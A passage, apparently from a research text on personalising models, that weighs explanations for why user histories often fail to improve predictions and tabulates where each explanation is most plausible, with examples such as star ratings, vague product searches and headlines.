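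Some of the explanations conflict. If people's answers hardly differ, a model can't be missing much information about their differences. Longer histories should help if the problem is too little data, but they may do nothing, or even cause harm, if the problem is that the model can't pick out the useful records.

The likeliest explanation depends on the task:

| Explanation | Where it is most plausible | Example |
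|---|---|---|
| People differ little | The request nearly determines the answer | Star ratings predicted from the review text |
| Too little data | Each user has few, noisy records and private weights to train | Private adapters for people with about ten tagged films |
| Unused information | The preference is only implied, and the model has no practice with such histories | Vague product searches |
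| Irrelevant or outdated records | Preferences are specific to each item or change quickly | Survey questions unrelated to the earlier answers |
| Failure to recognise the best answer | Many different answers are acceptable | Headlines |
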